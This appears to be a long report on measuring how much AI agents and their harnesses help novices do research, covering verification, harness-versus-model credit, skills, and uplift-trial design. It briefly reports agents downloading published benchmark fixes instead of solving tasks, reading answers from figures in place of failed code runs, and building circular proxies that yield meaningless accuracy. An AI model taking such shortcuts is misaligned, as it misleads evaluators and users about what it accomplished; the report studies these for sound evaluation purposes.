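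The physics blog post *Some HEP-TH News* reports that people at Anthropic gave Claude a one-sentence problem statement and then mostly told it to keep going. The run cost one to two thousand dollars, and the post raises the question of whether anybody with that much money and no expertise could now replace the theorists who do such calculations. Almost anyone could have typed the prompts, but Lance Dixon, a specialist, validated the answer with his own techniques. A novice would need a specialist like Dixon to check the answer, or a version of his tests that she could run herself.

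Checking results against known test cases suits software and standard statistical methods, especially when an agent is rewriting a program that people already trust. In one of the eight software projects, a team compared a new program for locating DNA sequences with the old one on 10,000 short yeast sequences, and the two agreed in more than 99.8% of cases. A novice can read that percentage as easily as an expert, but may not know whether the disagreements matter. A new kind of analysis has no trusted program to compare with, so its developers have to invent the test cases.

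Reruns are most useful in data analysis. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, points out that it is now trivial to have an agent repeat a published analysis and vary it. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis when the variations cover every reasonable combination of choices. If the accountant's analysis involves six choices with two options each, such as whether to drop meadows with missing years, there are 64 versions. If mowing appears to matter in only ten of them, she has good reason to doubt her conclusion, even if she knows no ecology. But if none of the 64 accounts for the change in counting time, they may all give the same wrong answer.

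A second model can review almost any kind of research at little cost. Suppose the novice accepts a result only if three models all accept it, and each model judges results as well as she does and makes independent errors. The three would accept 73% of the right results (0.9³) and 22% of the wrong ones (0.6³). With an agent that is right 70% of the time, 89% of the accepted results would be right, up from 78% when she judges alone. Matching the expert would take six such models, which together would reject nearly half of the right results. Adding models doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes, and Claude, GPT and Gemini did miss some of the same terms in Schwartz's physics project.

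Review by another model can also take many rounds. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude designed, ran and wrote up studies under a person's direction, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Eight of the studies needed between three and 11 rounds to pass, and the main one needed 21. In every case, the reviewer still found substantive problems in the second-to-last round. Its reviews were clearly useful, but a novice who stopped after two rounds would have been left with known faults in every study. Passing the last round shows only that the reviewer had no serious objections left, not that the study is right. No human rated or adjudicated anything in that work.

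Software makers are also building simpler checks into their products. Anthropic advertises a background reviewer in *Claude Science (beta)* that flags wrong citations, numbers it can't trace and figures that don't match. This kind of reviewer can be used on any paper with data and references, and it might have caught some of the invented results. But it would not have flagged a skylark paper that had correct citations and traceable numbers but left out the change in counting time.

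In laboratory science, the most convincing check is often another experiment. If an agent designs a protein to attach to a particular target, a laboratory can measure whether it does, so the novice does not have to judge the design by reading it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that verification in such fields is more complex and expensive than in mathematics. The novice would have to pay for the measurement and might need a biologist to tell her whether a positive signal means the protein attaches specifically to the target or sticks to everything in the dish.

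## Separating the model from the harness

If an automatic reviewer catches a mistake in the accountant's paper, part of the credit belongs to whoever built the reviewer, because the same model in a product without one might have let the mistake through. When her results improve from one year to the next, the cause could be a better model, better software around it, or a better match between the two.

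### What each part can change

Giving a model tools can change what a test measures. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents web access in some early runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix instead of working it out. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

Giving a model a tool can also make its results worse. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' own code. GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a figure in 56% of runs in a harness called CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in OpenAI's Codex. Across the models they tested, reading a figure worked 93% of the time after the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when agents did it in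 place of a failed run.

Stored notes determine how much of what the model learned at step 20 is still available at step 200. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how a model lost earlier information while playing puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output as before.

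Dividing the work into roles gives each agent a narrow job and only the information that job requires. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) describes a harness for theoretical physics with nine roles. A surveyor lists known methods, a planner sets the strategy and the checks that an answer must pass, and an orchestrator hands out tasks. One worker derives results on paper, and another writes and runs code. A reviewer examines each result, a senior critic looks for contradictions between results, and an adjudicator settles disputes. A formatter writes up the answer.

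On the one CritPt problem with a public solution, Google's Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts on its own and in all 20 attempts inside the physics-intern harness. With a simpler harness, in which a single manager agent created helper agents as needed, it succeeded in 85% of attempts. This problem was easier than most in the benchmark, so the gap between the two harnesses may not hold for the rest.

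Review steps can introduce errors as well as remove them. In one run, the senior critic objected that a correct formula gave a probability of 6.78. The adjudicator recalculated it, got about 0.25 and dismissed the objection. Across the benchmark, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adjudicator upheld 60% of the objections to results that had already passed review. Reviewing and settling disputes accounted for about 37% of the output, roughly as much as the physics.

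Retries matter when a model stops for a trivial reason, such as reaching the developer's cap on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when it hits the cap, but OpenCode, another harness, does not. In Liu and Han's tests with Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the cap, and 33 of those failed.

The budget limits everything else because each note, review and retry uses tokens, the short pieces of text that providers count to measure and price a model's work.

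### Two models with and without a harness

Hugging Face ran physics-intern on all 70 CritPt problems with several models. The table shows scores for two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, with and without physics-intern. The scores without it come from the public leaderboard.

| Model | Alone | With physics-intern | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0% | 21.4% | 13.4 points |
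| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% | 13.7 points |
| Gain from the model | 9.7 points | 10.0 points | |

Going from Kimi alone to Gemini in the harness adds 23.4 points. If the model changes first, the model accounts for 9.7 points and the harness for 13.7. If the harness comes first, it accounts for 13.4 and the model for 10.0. The two answers differ by the interaction, the extra gain from having both:

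interaction = (31.4 − 21.4) − (17.7 − 8.0) = 0.3 points

With an interaction this small, the order hardly matters. It matters much more when Gemini 3 Flash takes Kimi's place. Flash scored 8.6% alone and 15.7% in the harness, so the interaction is

(31.4 − 15.7) − (17.7 − 8.6) = 6.6 points

The total gain is now 22.8 points, and the two orders divide it differently:

| Order | Credit to the model | Credit to the harness |
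|---|---|---|
| Better model first | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| Harness first | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| Average of both | 12.4 | 10.4 |

The harness accounts for 60% of the improvement if it is added last, and the model accounts for 69% if it is added last. A seller of either one could therefore truthfully attribute most of the improvement to their own product.

Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the model and the harness alike, and their shares always add up to the total. Each share includes half of the interaction by convention, not because of evidence about how the gain arose. If Pro gained more because it could act on the reviewer's comments while Flash could not, the four scores don't show whether the 6.6 points should be credited to the comments or to Pro's ability to use them.

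The interaction between model and harness also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. The harness multiplied Flash's score by 1.83 and Pro's by 1.77, so their interaction nearly disappears as a ratio. But it multiplied Kimi's score by 2.7, so the interaction that was negligible in points becomes large as a ratio.

With more models and harnesses, researchers usually divide up the variance of the scores instead. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates it into a model effect, a harness effect, their interaction and the variation between repeated runs, and defines the "harness share" as the harness effect plus the whole interaction. For Kimi and Gemini, the harness share is 65% of the variance, compared with 58% of the points, because variance squares the differences, which exaggerates the larger one. The result can also depend on which other models are compared. In *Harness-Bench*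 (2026), leaving out one model cut the estimated interaction between a different model and the Goose harness from 4.6 points to 1.9.

All of these splits are rough. One CritPt problem is worth 1.4 points, so even the interaction of 6.6 points amounts to fewer than five problems. The starting score is also uncertain, because when Hugging Face ran Kimi alone on its own computers, Kimi scored 5.7% and the interaction with Gemini became −2.0. In 56 of those 70 attempts, Kimi reached the cap of 65,536 output tokens without giving an answer. The harness avoided this by spreading the work over about 32 shorter calls per problem. Some of its gain therefore came from avoiding the cap, and a higher cap might have produced part of that gain without any reviewers or critics.

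### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle games, reports a larger difference between harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long records.

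Those are the best scores in each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points with maximum reasoning to about 80 with low reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

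ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with fixed rules and definite goals that take no specialist knowledge to play, so it is not a test of science. But this makes the cause of the gap easier to identify, because the adapter's features manage memory and add no expertise about the games. Long research projects also depend on remembering what has already failed, though the gap might be smaller there because many research agents save notes and results in files. For example, physics-intern keeps a list of dead ends.

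Some comparisons between models were also misleading because the scores came from different harnesses. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Of that 92.1-point difference, Astra led by 54.9 points when both models used the Standard harness, and switching Astra to the adapter added the other 37.2. Comparing the models in the adapter instead would require Sol's adapter score on the same games. OpenAI's test of Sol used the public games, so it doesn't provide that score.

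### Harnesses that add little

METR mostly measures time horizons with its own general-purpose harnesses, and people often suspect that commercial coding agents would do better. In February, METR (2026) tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, where copies of the model advise, propose actions and rate them.

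METR estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in late 2025 came from harnesses, and that METR misses it because it never tests models in Claude Code or Codex. METR had run such tests since April 2025 and seen no major improvement. But METR notes that people usually check in on these products while the agent is working. No one did so in the tests, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how much Claude Code or Codex adds when a person is using it.

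Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified to see whether changing the harness affects outcomes more than rerunning the same one. Rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of 12 comparisons.

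The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably in part because of the cut-off responses, but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also finds that the model matters more than the harness. Across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. That ratio depends on which models and harnesses are compared, since adding one very weak model would raise it without making any harness less useful.

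A simple harness may perform as well as the developers' own. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a single-agent harness matched or beat the developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases on coding and terminal tasks.

### When the gains fade

The gain from a harness should shrink once models do for themselves what the harness made them do, such as planning or checking an answer. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects coding scores that fit this prediction. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The odds ratio between the best and worst harness also fell, from 2.1 to 1.3, so the narrower range is not only due to strong models having less room to improve. However, the scores come from different sources, and the Claude range combines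 two models.

On CritPt, the 31.4% that Gemini reached in the physics-intern harness was the highest score Hugging Face knew of in spring 2026, but by late November Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it with no harness. In Hugging Face's early tests, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seemed to gain less from physics-intern than the Gemini models did.

Gains from a better harness last longer when it removes an obstacle that a more capable model would still face. For example, even a more capable model can't use reasoning that the harness has deleted. Astra gained 37 points from better memory, even though it was far stronger than Sol.

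New models can also score much lower in a harness that doesn't suit them. On the 39 reproduction tasks used by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a difference of 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better in CORE-Agent, scoring 100% there and 92.3% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks.

The harness also affects measurements of uplift. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized study in which five of the paper's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, reproduced results from 20 papers. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with GPT-5.4 in Codex. That speed-up reflects the combination of model and harness. Had they used the same model in CORE-Agent, they might have spent much of the saved time correcting its work.

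### Choosing a harness for the test

One model can have several scores, so evaluators need a rule for choosing which one to report as the model's capability. Each of the usual rules selects a score that measures something different.

A common harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, but the result depends on how much the harness does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes one extreme, in which the harness makes every critical decision and the models tie, and another in which the model does everything. The second extreme reveals differences in judgement, but a weak model may also fail because it can't copy out the final records correctly. A common harness may also favour one model over another. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in the ReAct harness and GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

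Testing a model in its developer's own harness measures what customers get. OpenAI argues for this approach because the harness's settings match how it trains its models and how people use them. The choice of harness can affect scores as much as a new model does. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a common harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. If two developers each use their own harness, the difference between their scores therefore reflects their software as well as their models. ARC Prize now reports results from both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

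Testing a model with the best harness known shows what a determined user could achieve, which is what a safety team needs to know. The score is only a lower bound on what people may later achieve, but it can be too high if the evaluator picks the harness after seeing the results. On the reproduction tasks, choosing the most successful harness for each task would raise GPT-5.4's score to 100%, but nobody could have made those choices in advance. *Harness-Bench* avoids this problem by choosing harnesses on some tasks and measuring the gain on others.

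For a trial with people like the accountant, the developer's own harness is usually the right choice, because that is what she would open on her computer. If the trial is meant to set an upper limit on misuse, the participants need the best harness the evaluators can find.

### Matching the budgets

A harness can raise a score simply by spending more. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and each question has only two possible answers. If the harness asks three times and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 65% of the time, provided the attempts are independent. This raises the cost without adding any knowledge or skill. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for scientific research, therefore records what each agent spends. It also gives agents standard search tools over the same collection of papers, since an agent with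 a better collection could otherwise score higher without being better at research.

On CritPt, physics-intern with Kimi used about 15 times as many tokens as Kimi alone. Two comparisons suggest that the extra computation doesn't explain all of the gain. On the public problem, Hugging Face tried a method that generates several answers and repeatedly combines them, at about 20 times the cost of a single attempt. It succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 5% for a single attempt and 100% for physics-intern. It fell short because it kept recombining answers that shared the same mistake. On the full benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 DeepThink, which reasons at length, scored 25.7% at about $10 per problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro in physics-intern scored 31.4% for under $5.

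The evaluator still has to choose whether to match token count, price or time. Runs with the same token count can differ in price, because providers charge less for text the model has already processed, and runs with the same price can take very different amounts of time. In tests by Liu and Han with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. On the same budget, OpenCode could therefore have attempted about three times as much work.

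Which of two harnesses scores higher may depend on the budget, as it does for agents and people in RE-Bench. If evaluators report scores at several budgets, a novice can look up the result for her own budget.

### Expertise inside the tools

So far, the harnesses have mostly supplied memory, structure and money. The case is harder when a novice's agent uses knowledge that experts have written down. Developers package this knowledge as a skill, which is a folder of instructions for a type of task and may also hold scripts, templates and reference material. Claude Science, which Anthropic launched in beta on 30 June 2026, comes with many skills.

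Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent with more than 60 curated skills and connectors for fields such as genomics and structural biology. The connectors link the agent to outside tools and data. A laboratory can also save its own analysis as a skill, which later sessions can use automatically. A student who joins the laboratory a year later would then use her predecessors' methods whether or not she understands them.

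Some of this expertise comes from early users. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* reports that researchers testing the product asked for a "replication" button that makes the agent re-examine its own output sceptically, and that the button noticeably improved accuracy. The neuroscientist Jérôme Lecoq wrote roughly 20 skills for producing literature reviews. His team once needed up to two years to produce one such review, and he now has about ten. He still found mistakes, and he could only partly get the agent to judge the quality of the papers it cited.

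Like Schwartz's physics project, these accounts show what experts gain, but not how well a novice would do with Lecoq's 20 skills without being able to spot the mistakes he found.

Tests of agents working alone give better evidence of what written expertise adds. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills prepared by experts. The skills had to cover a class of problems and could not contain the answer to the task. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science, from 42.0% to 70.8%, though this covers only 14 tasks. The agents usually found and opened the relevant skills without help, so a novice might not need to know which one to ask for.

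Skills can partly replace a stronger model. In the same harness, GLM 5.1 with skills succeeded 58.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5.5 without them. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) finds that smaller models gain more than larger ones from the same developer. Models seem to need some minimum capability to benefit, however, since the weakest model in SkillsBench gained the least, 4.1 points.

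When Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills before starting a task, the success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills at all. This suggests that the human-written skills supplied something the models lacked, or at least could not write down unprompted. But that advantage may not last. In *Skill∞* (2026), an automatic method that repeatedly improves skills scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for skills written by experts. It beat the experts' skills in software engineering, media and mathematics, but not in natural science.

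### Who gets the credit

Suppose an ecologist writes a skill for analysing bird counts, and its first instruction is to list every change in the counting method. With it, the accountant's agent learns of the 2009 change in counting time and corrects for it. An invented trial then gives four groups of novices either the ecologist's text, the agent, both or neither:

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
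|---|---|---|
| Without the ecologist's text | 5% acceptable | 20% acceptable |
| With the ecologist's text | 8% acceptable | 45% acceptable |

The argument for crediting the model is that the text added only 3 points without it. People have had textbooks full of similar advice for decades. The agent turned that advice into finished analyses, and a later model might not need the text at all.

The ecologist could reply that the agent added only 15 points before she wrote the skill, and that the skill then added another 25. In products like Claude Science, toolmakers have an even stronger claim to credit, because their programs do some of the scientific work. Anthropic lists OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures, among the tools Claude can call. When a novice gets a good structure that way, much of the credit belongs to the people who built OpenFold3 and collected the data behind it.

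Averaging over both orders gives the agent 26 points and the text 14. But removing the agent from the full combination would lose 37 points, and removing the text would lose 25. These losses add up to 62 points, although the whole gain is only 40, so it is accurate to say of either one that most of the gain depends on it.

The remaining option is to credit the gain to the whole system. Of the 40 points, 22 appear only when novices have both the agent and the text, and the accountant has no reason to use them separately. This is the natural choice for measuring uplift, provided that the baseline is what she would otherwise have had. If the ecologist's text is freely available online, she could have read it without the agent, so access to the agent adds 37 points instead of 40.

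The right figure depends on the decision. A funder considering whether to pay ecologists to write more skills should look at the 25 points the text adds for people who already have the agent. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release can't control what outsiders will later write for it, so the developer should count what the model could do with their help, even when that help supplies expertise the model lacks.

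## What makes an uplift study valid

A developer who reads that an agent raised novices' success rate by 28 points will want to apply the figure to other people, other tasks and probably a newer model. How far it applies depends on how the experimenters ran the trial. Paskov and colleagues collected the problems that came up in the 16 studies their interviewees described. Only nine of those studies were public when the interviews took place in July and August 2025, and three were likely to stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

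### Construct, internal and external validity

Construct validity is how well the parts of a study match the concepts they are meant to represent. A trial meant to measure research ability has poor construct validity if it counts finished reports instead. Agents make this problem worse because, by default, they produce work that looks complete.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals the same agent and 30 minutes for a data-science exercise that a large company had used in hiring. The task was to predict which employees would leave, using data that, as the instructions pointed out, did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent built a substitute for the missing record from some of the variables, then used the same variables to predict it, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven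 of the 20 notebooks contained this error. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution, so a score for completeness would have favoured those who checked the agent's work least.

Internal validity is about whether the treatment caused the difference between the groups. The usual threat in AI trials is that the control group can get the treatment too. Patients who aren't given an experimental drug probably can't buy it, as one practitioner remarked, but anyone can open a chatbot at home.

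External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, settings and times. It is hard to achieve in uplift studies because people's skill with AI changes along with the technology. Another practitioner expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Recruitment can also limit what a result applies to. One team studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and nobody can recruit real attackers for a misuse study.

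Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. A one-day trial in a supervised room keeps the control group from using AI, but it hardly resembles how an accountant would work on a paper about skylarks. Letting participants work at home for two months is more realistic, but it gives the control group far more chances to break the rules and use AI.

### What goes wrong during a trial

The AI system may change while a trial is running. One practitioner had planned a cybersecurity study around a public model, but it began to refuse more requests after an update, and the team could not get the earlier version back. In the Boston laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues chose to give participants GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Everyone with models got the new ones at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group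 stayed fair. But because the models changed over the summer, the result can't show what effect any one of them would have had.

Practitioners would like developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. An independent team would then depend on the developer's cooperation, which may be hard to get and keep, and its participants may end up with a model that ordinary customers no longer use. The team could avoid this dependence by running an open model on its own servers, though the best closed models may be stronger.

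Control groups can use AI without meaning to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests in chemistry and biology, points out that search engines now include AI and that much online text is AI-generated. Control participants may also use a chatbot after hours or pick up tips from the group with AI access.

Even moderate cheating in the control group can substantially increase the number of participants a study needs. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without an agent and 30% with one. If a fifth of the control group secretly use the agent and benefit as much as the people assigned to it, the control group's success rate rises to 14%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 16. The study then needs about 100 people per group instead of 60 to detect the uplift equally reliably.

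Bonuses for good results give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. To prevent or detect cheating, the practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to it. Hong and colleagues used study laptops and blocked email and messaging as well as AI. These measures work, but they also remove help that participants would normally have, so the trial no longer measures uplift over their real alternative to AI.

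Removing control-group participants who broke the rules by using AI can bias the result, since they may have been the ones who were struggling. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis and using exclusions only as a check.

Because people differ in their skill with AI, experimenters must also decide whose skill the trial should represent. In Boston, some participants given models hardly used them, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens. Experimenters can train everybody first, recruit only people with a certain level of skill, or measure skill beforehand and balance the groups on it. Training takes time and makes participants better prepared than the public. Recruiting only skilled users leaves out many of the people an agent might newly enable. Balancing the groups includes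 these people, but getting separate results for beginners and experienced users requires a much larger sample.

Participants cannot be blinded to whether they are working with an AI system. People who expect it to help may try harder, or may stop checking. Those without it may give up early, as some of Zhang's novices perhaps did. Experimenters can still hide the condition from the staff who assess the work. In Boston, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups so that the assessors could not guess who had produced what. This removes bias in marking but does not change the participants' expectations. A trial comparing two models could hide which one each person has, but it would have no unassisted group.

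Some practitioners see no need to remove the effect of participants' expectations, because they regard expectations as part of ordinary AI use. That makes sense for a laboratory head deciding whether to buy an agent, but a claim about the model's own capability requires separating it from participants' effort.

Finally, a trial has to fix the task, which rules out approaches that a real user might take. The Boston participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks instead of as one project. Outside a trial, the accountant could ask an easier question, use a different dataset or find a co-author. If an agent adds 2 points with the approach in the trial and 30 with one that the experimenters left out, the trial will show almost no uplift, even though users will choose the approach that adds 30.

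One remedy is a shared library of tasks that specialists have reviewed and that covers more routes. Sharing would spread the cost, but Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers may settle on whatever is easy to measure. Widely used tasks are also more likely to end up in a model's training data.

### Results about models that have been replaced

The Boston trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, counts four frontier model launches while the trial was running. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too little time for a trial that takes eight weeks in the laboratory and many months to prepare.

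Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside the quick tests that developers already run on each model, to check how far those tests can be trusted. Because this leaves some risk between trials, he limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial reveals a problem with a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten its safeguards, but it can't do that once people have downloaded the model.

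The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. That cost is within the range of well-known biology benchmarks. Righetti estimates that one on virology cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. He considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, a bigger obstacle than money.

He also argues that adding another model is straightforward because most of the cost is fixed. The laboratory and procedures are fixed costs, but each model needs its own group of participants, and splitting one group between two models makes both estimates less precise.

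A careful trial can still be useful after the models it tested are no longer in use. The Boston control group showed how rarely novices complete the core tasks with the internet alone, which experts had disagreed about. That figure should stay accurate longer than the one for the models. But even a trial of a current model measures only how well users perform now. Paskov and colleagues report that people often want to know how well users will perform after years of practice with a model.

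### Faster and cheaper designs

Researchers can use old transcripts to answer some questions about new models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the Boston participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right materials for the cloning task, and 12 of them completed it. But many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, only 29 had used both the right fragments and a suitable method.

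The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count. This was another construct problem, because someone can request a set of materials that includes the right ones without having chosen correctly. The reanalysis strengthens the case that bad advice held people back. But the 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so 41% may overestimate what the others would have achieved with correct advice.

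Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. Such a comparison needs no new participants, but it shows only whether the advice has improved, not whether novices would follow it or what they would have asked after a different first answer.

Another option is to observe a few people closely. After a pilot with ten people, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than aim for statistical power. Observation is the better way to find a broken interface or a confusing answer. But a developer with a threshold for how much a model can help novices has to decide whether a model crosses it, and ten people are too few to give a usable success rate.

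Forecasts need no trial participants. The Forecasting Research Institute could also ask its forecasters what the Boston result meant for biological risk, which no laboratory trial can measure. But their forecast of the result was too high, so forecasts are a poor substitute for a trial of something new.

Companies often release a product to some customers before others. If the order is random, or at least unrelated to ability, researchers can compare customers who have the product with those still waiting, at little cost. However, researchers can't control what people work on, and the waiting customers may use a competitor's model. Researchers can also run a pilot with AI agents in place of human participants. This may expose a faulty task cheaply, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

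Righetti mentions continuous trials, which would enrol new people as models appear, for periods that need constant evidence. A continuous trial keeps the randomized comparison and avoids setting up a new trial for each model, but it doesn't reduce the number of people needed. If a comparison needs 120 novices and the team can enrol 20 a month, the result still takes six months. For safety decisions, the best compromise is probably to run a large trial occasionally and use transcripts and small studies in between to judge whether its result still applies.

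### A trial with novices, students and experts

No published trial compares novices, students and experts on whole research projects with and without an agent. The design below makes this comparison for ecological data analysis, which people can complete at a computer. Its numbers are assumptions unless a source is given.

There are three skill levels: novices with no training in ecology, first-year doctoral students in the subject, and ecologists who have published similar analyses. At each level, chance assigns people to one of three conditions:

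- the internet, with AI blocked
- the internet and a chat model
- the internet and an agent in a fixed harness

The chat assistant and the agent run the same model version, so they differ only in the harness. All participants get the same statistical software, and none may ask other people for help. The agent also attempts each problem several times without a human. Experimenters can randomly assign tools but not training, so the trial can show that the agent caused a gain among novices, but not that training caused a difference between novices and experts.

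Each participant spends 40 hours on one of six unpublished problems. Ten people from each cell (one skill level in one condition) work on each problem. Ecologists with unpublished work could write the questions without hinting at promising approaches, as AI researchers did for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They could also simulate the data, for example with a known effect of mowing on skylarks, so that they know what a correct analysis should find. As in most tests, participants don't choose the question.

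Three of the six problems contain a trap like the missing record in the study by Ma and colleagues. One trap, for example, is an unannounced change in the time of day when people counted the birds. The experimenters check beforehand that the agent usually falls for each trap when working alone. They don't put a trap in every problem, because that would make the agent look worse than it is on ordinary data.

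After the main problem, every participant uses the tools of their own condition to judge ten short reports, five sound and five with planted errors. This measures how many right and wrong results each group accepts. The 60 people in a cell make 300 judgements of flawed reports. If they accept 60% of these reports, the margin of error is about 6 points, or somewhat more because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. The margin for a 30% success rate on the main problem is about 12 points. People who know they are looking for errors will probably find more than they would in normal work, so the traps in the main problems are also needed.

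Two ecologists grade each analysis without knowing which condition it came from. An analysis succeeds if it reaches the known answer within a set tolerance and both graders accept the reasoning as competent. Polished prose may reveal that an agent wrote a report, so everyone submits on the same form. The graders also guess the condition, and if they are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

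The main comparison is between novices with the agent and novices with the internet. Rearranging the power formula from the Boston trial gives the number of people that each cell needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁:

n = 2.8² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a rise from 10% to 30%, that is

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 59

or about 60. Nine cells of 60 make 540 people, and at $50 an hour their pay comes to

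540 × 40 × $50 = $1,080,000

The true cost would be higher. METR paid experienced programmers $150 an hour in its first trial, and paying the 180 experts at that rate would add $720,000. Grading the 600 reports would add $240,000 if two graders each spent two hours on every report at $100 an hour. Computing would add $200 for each person or run that uses the agent, bringing the total to about $2.1 million, excluding staff, recruitment and writing the problems.

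Sixty people per cell are enough for the main comparison but few others. The table gives the number needed for some alternatives, again with an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Effect to detect | Significance threshold | People per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 10% to 30% | 0.05 | 60 |
| Rise from 10% to 30% | 0.005 | 100 |
| Rise from 10% to 20% | 0.05 | 200 |
| 20% with chat, 30% with the agent | 0.05 | 290 |
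| Novices rise from 10% to 30%, experts stay at 60% | 0.05 | 150 |

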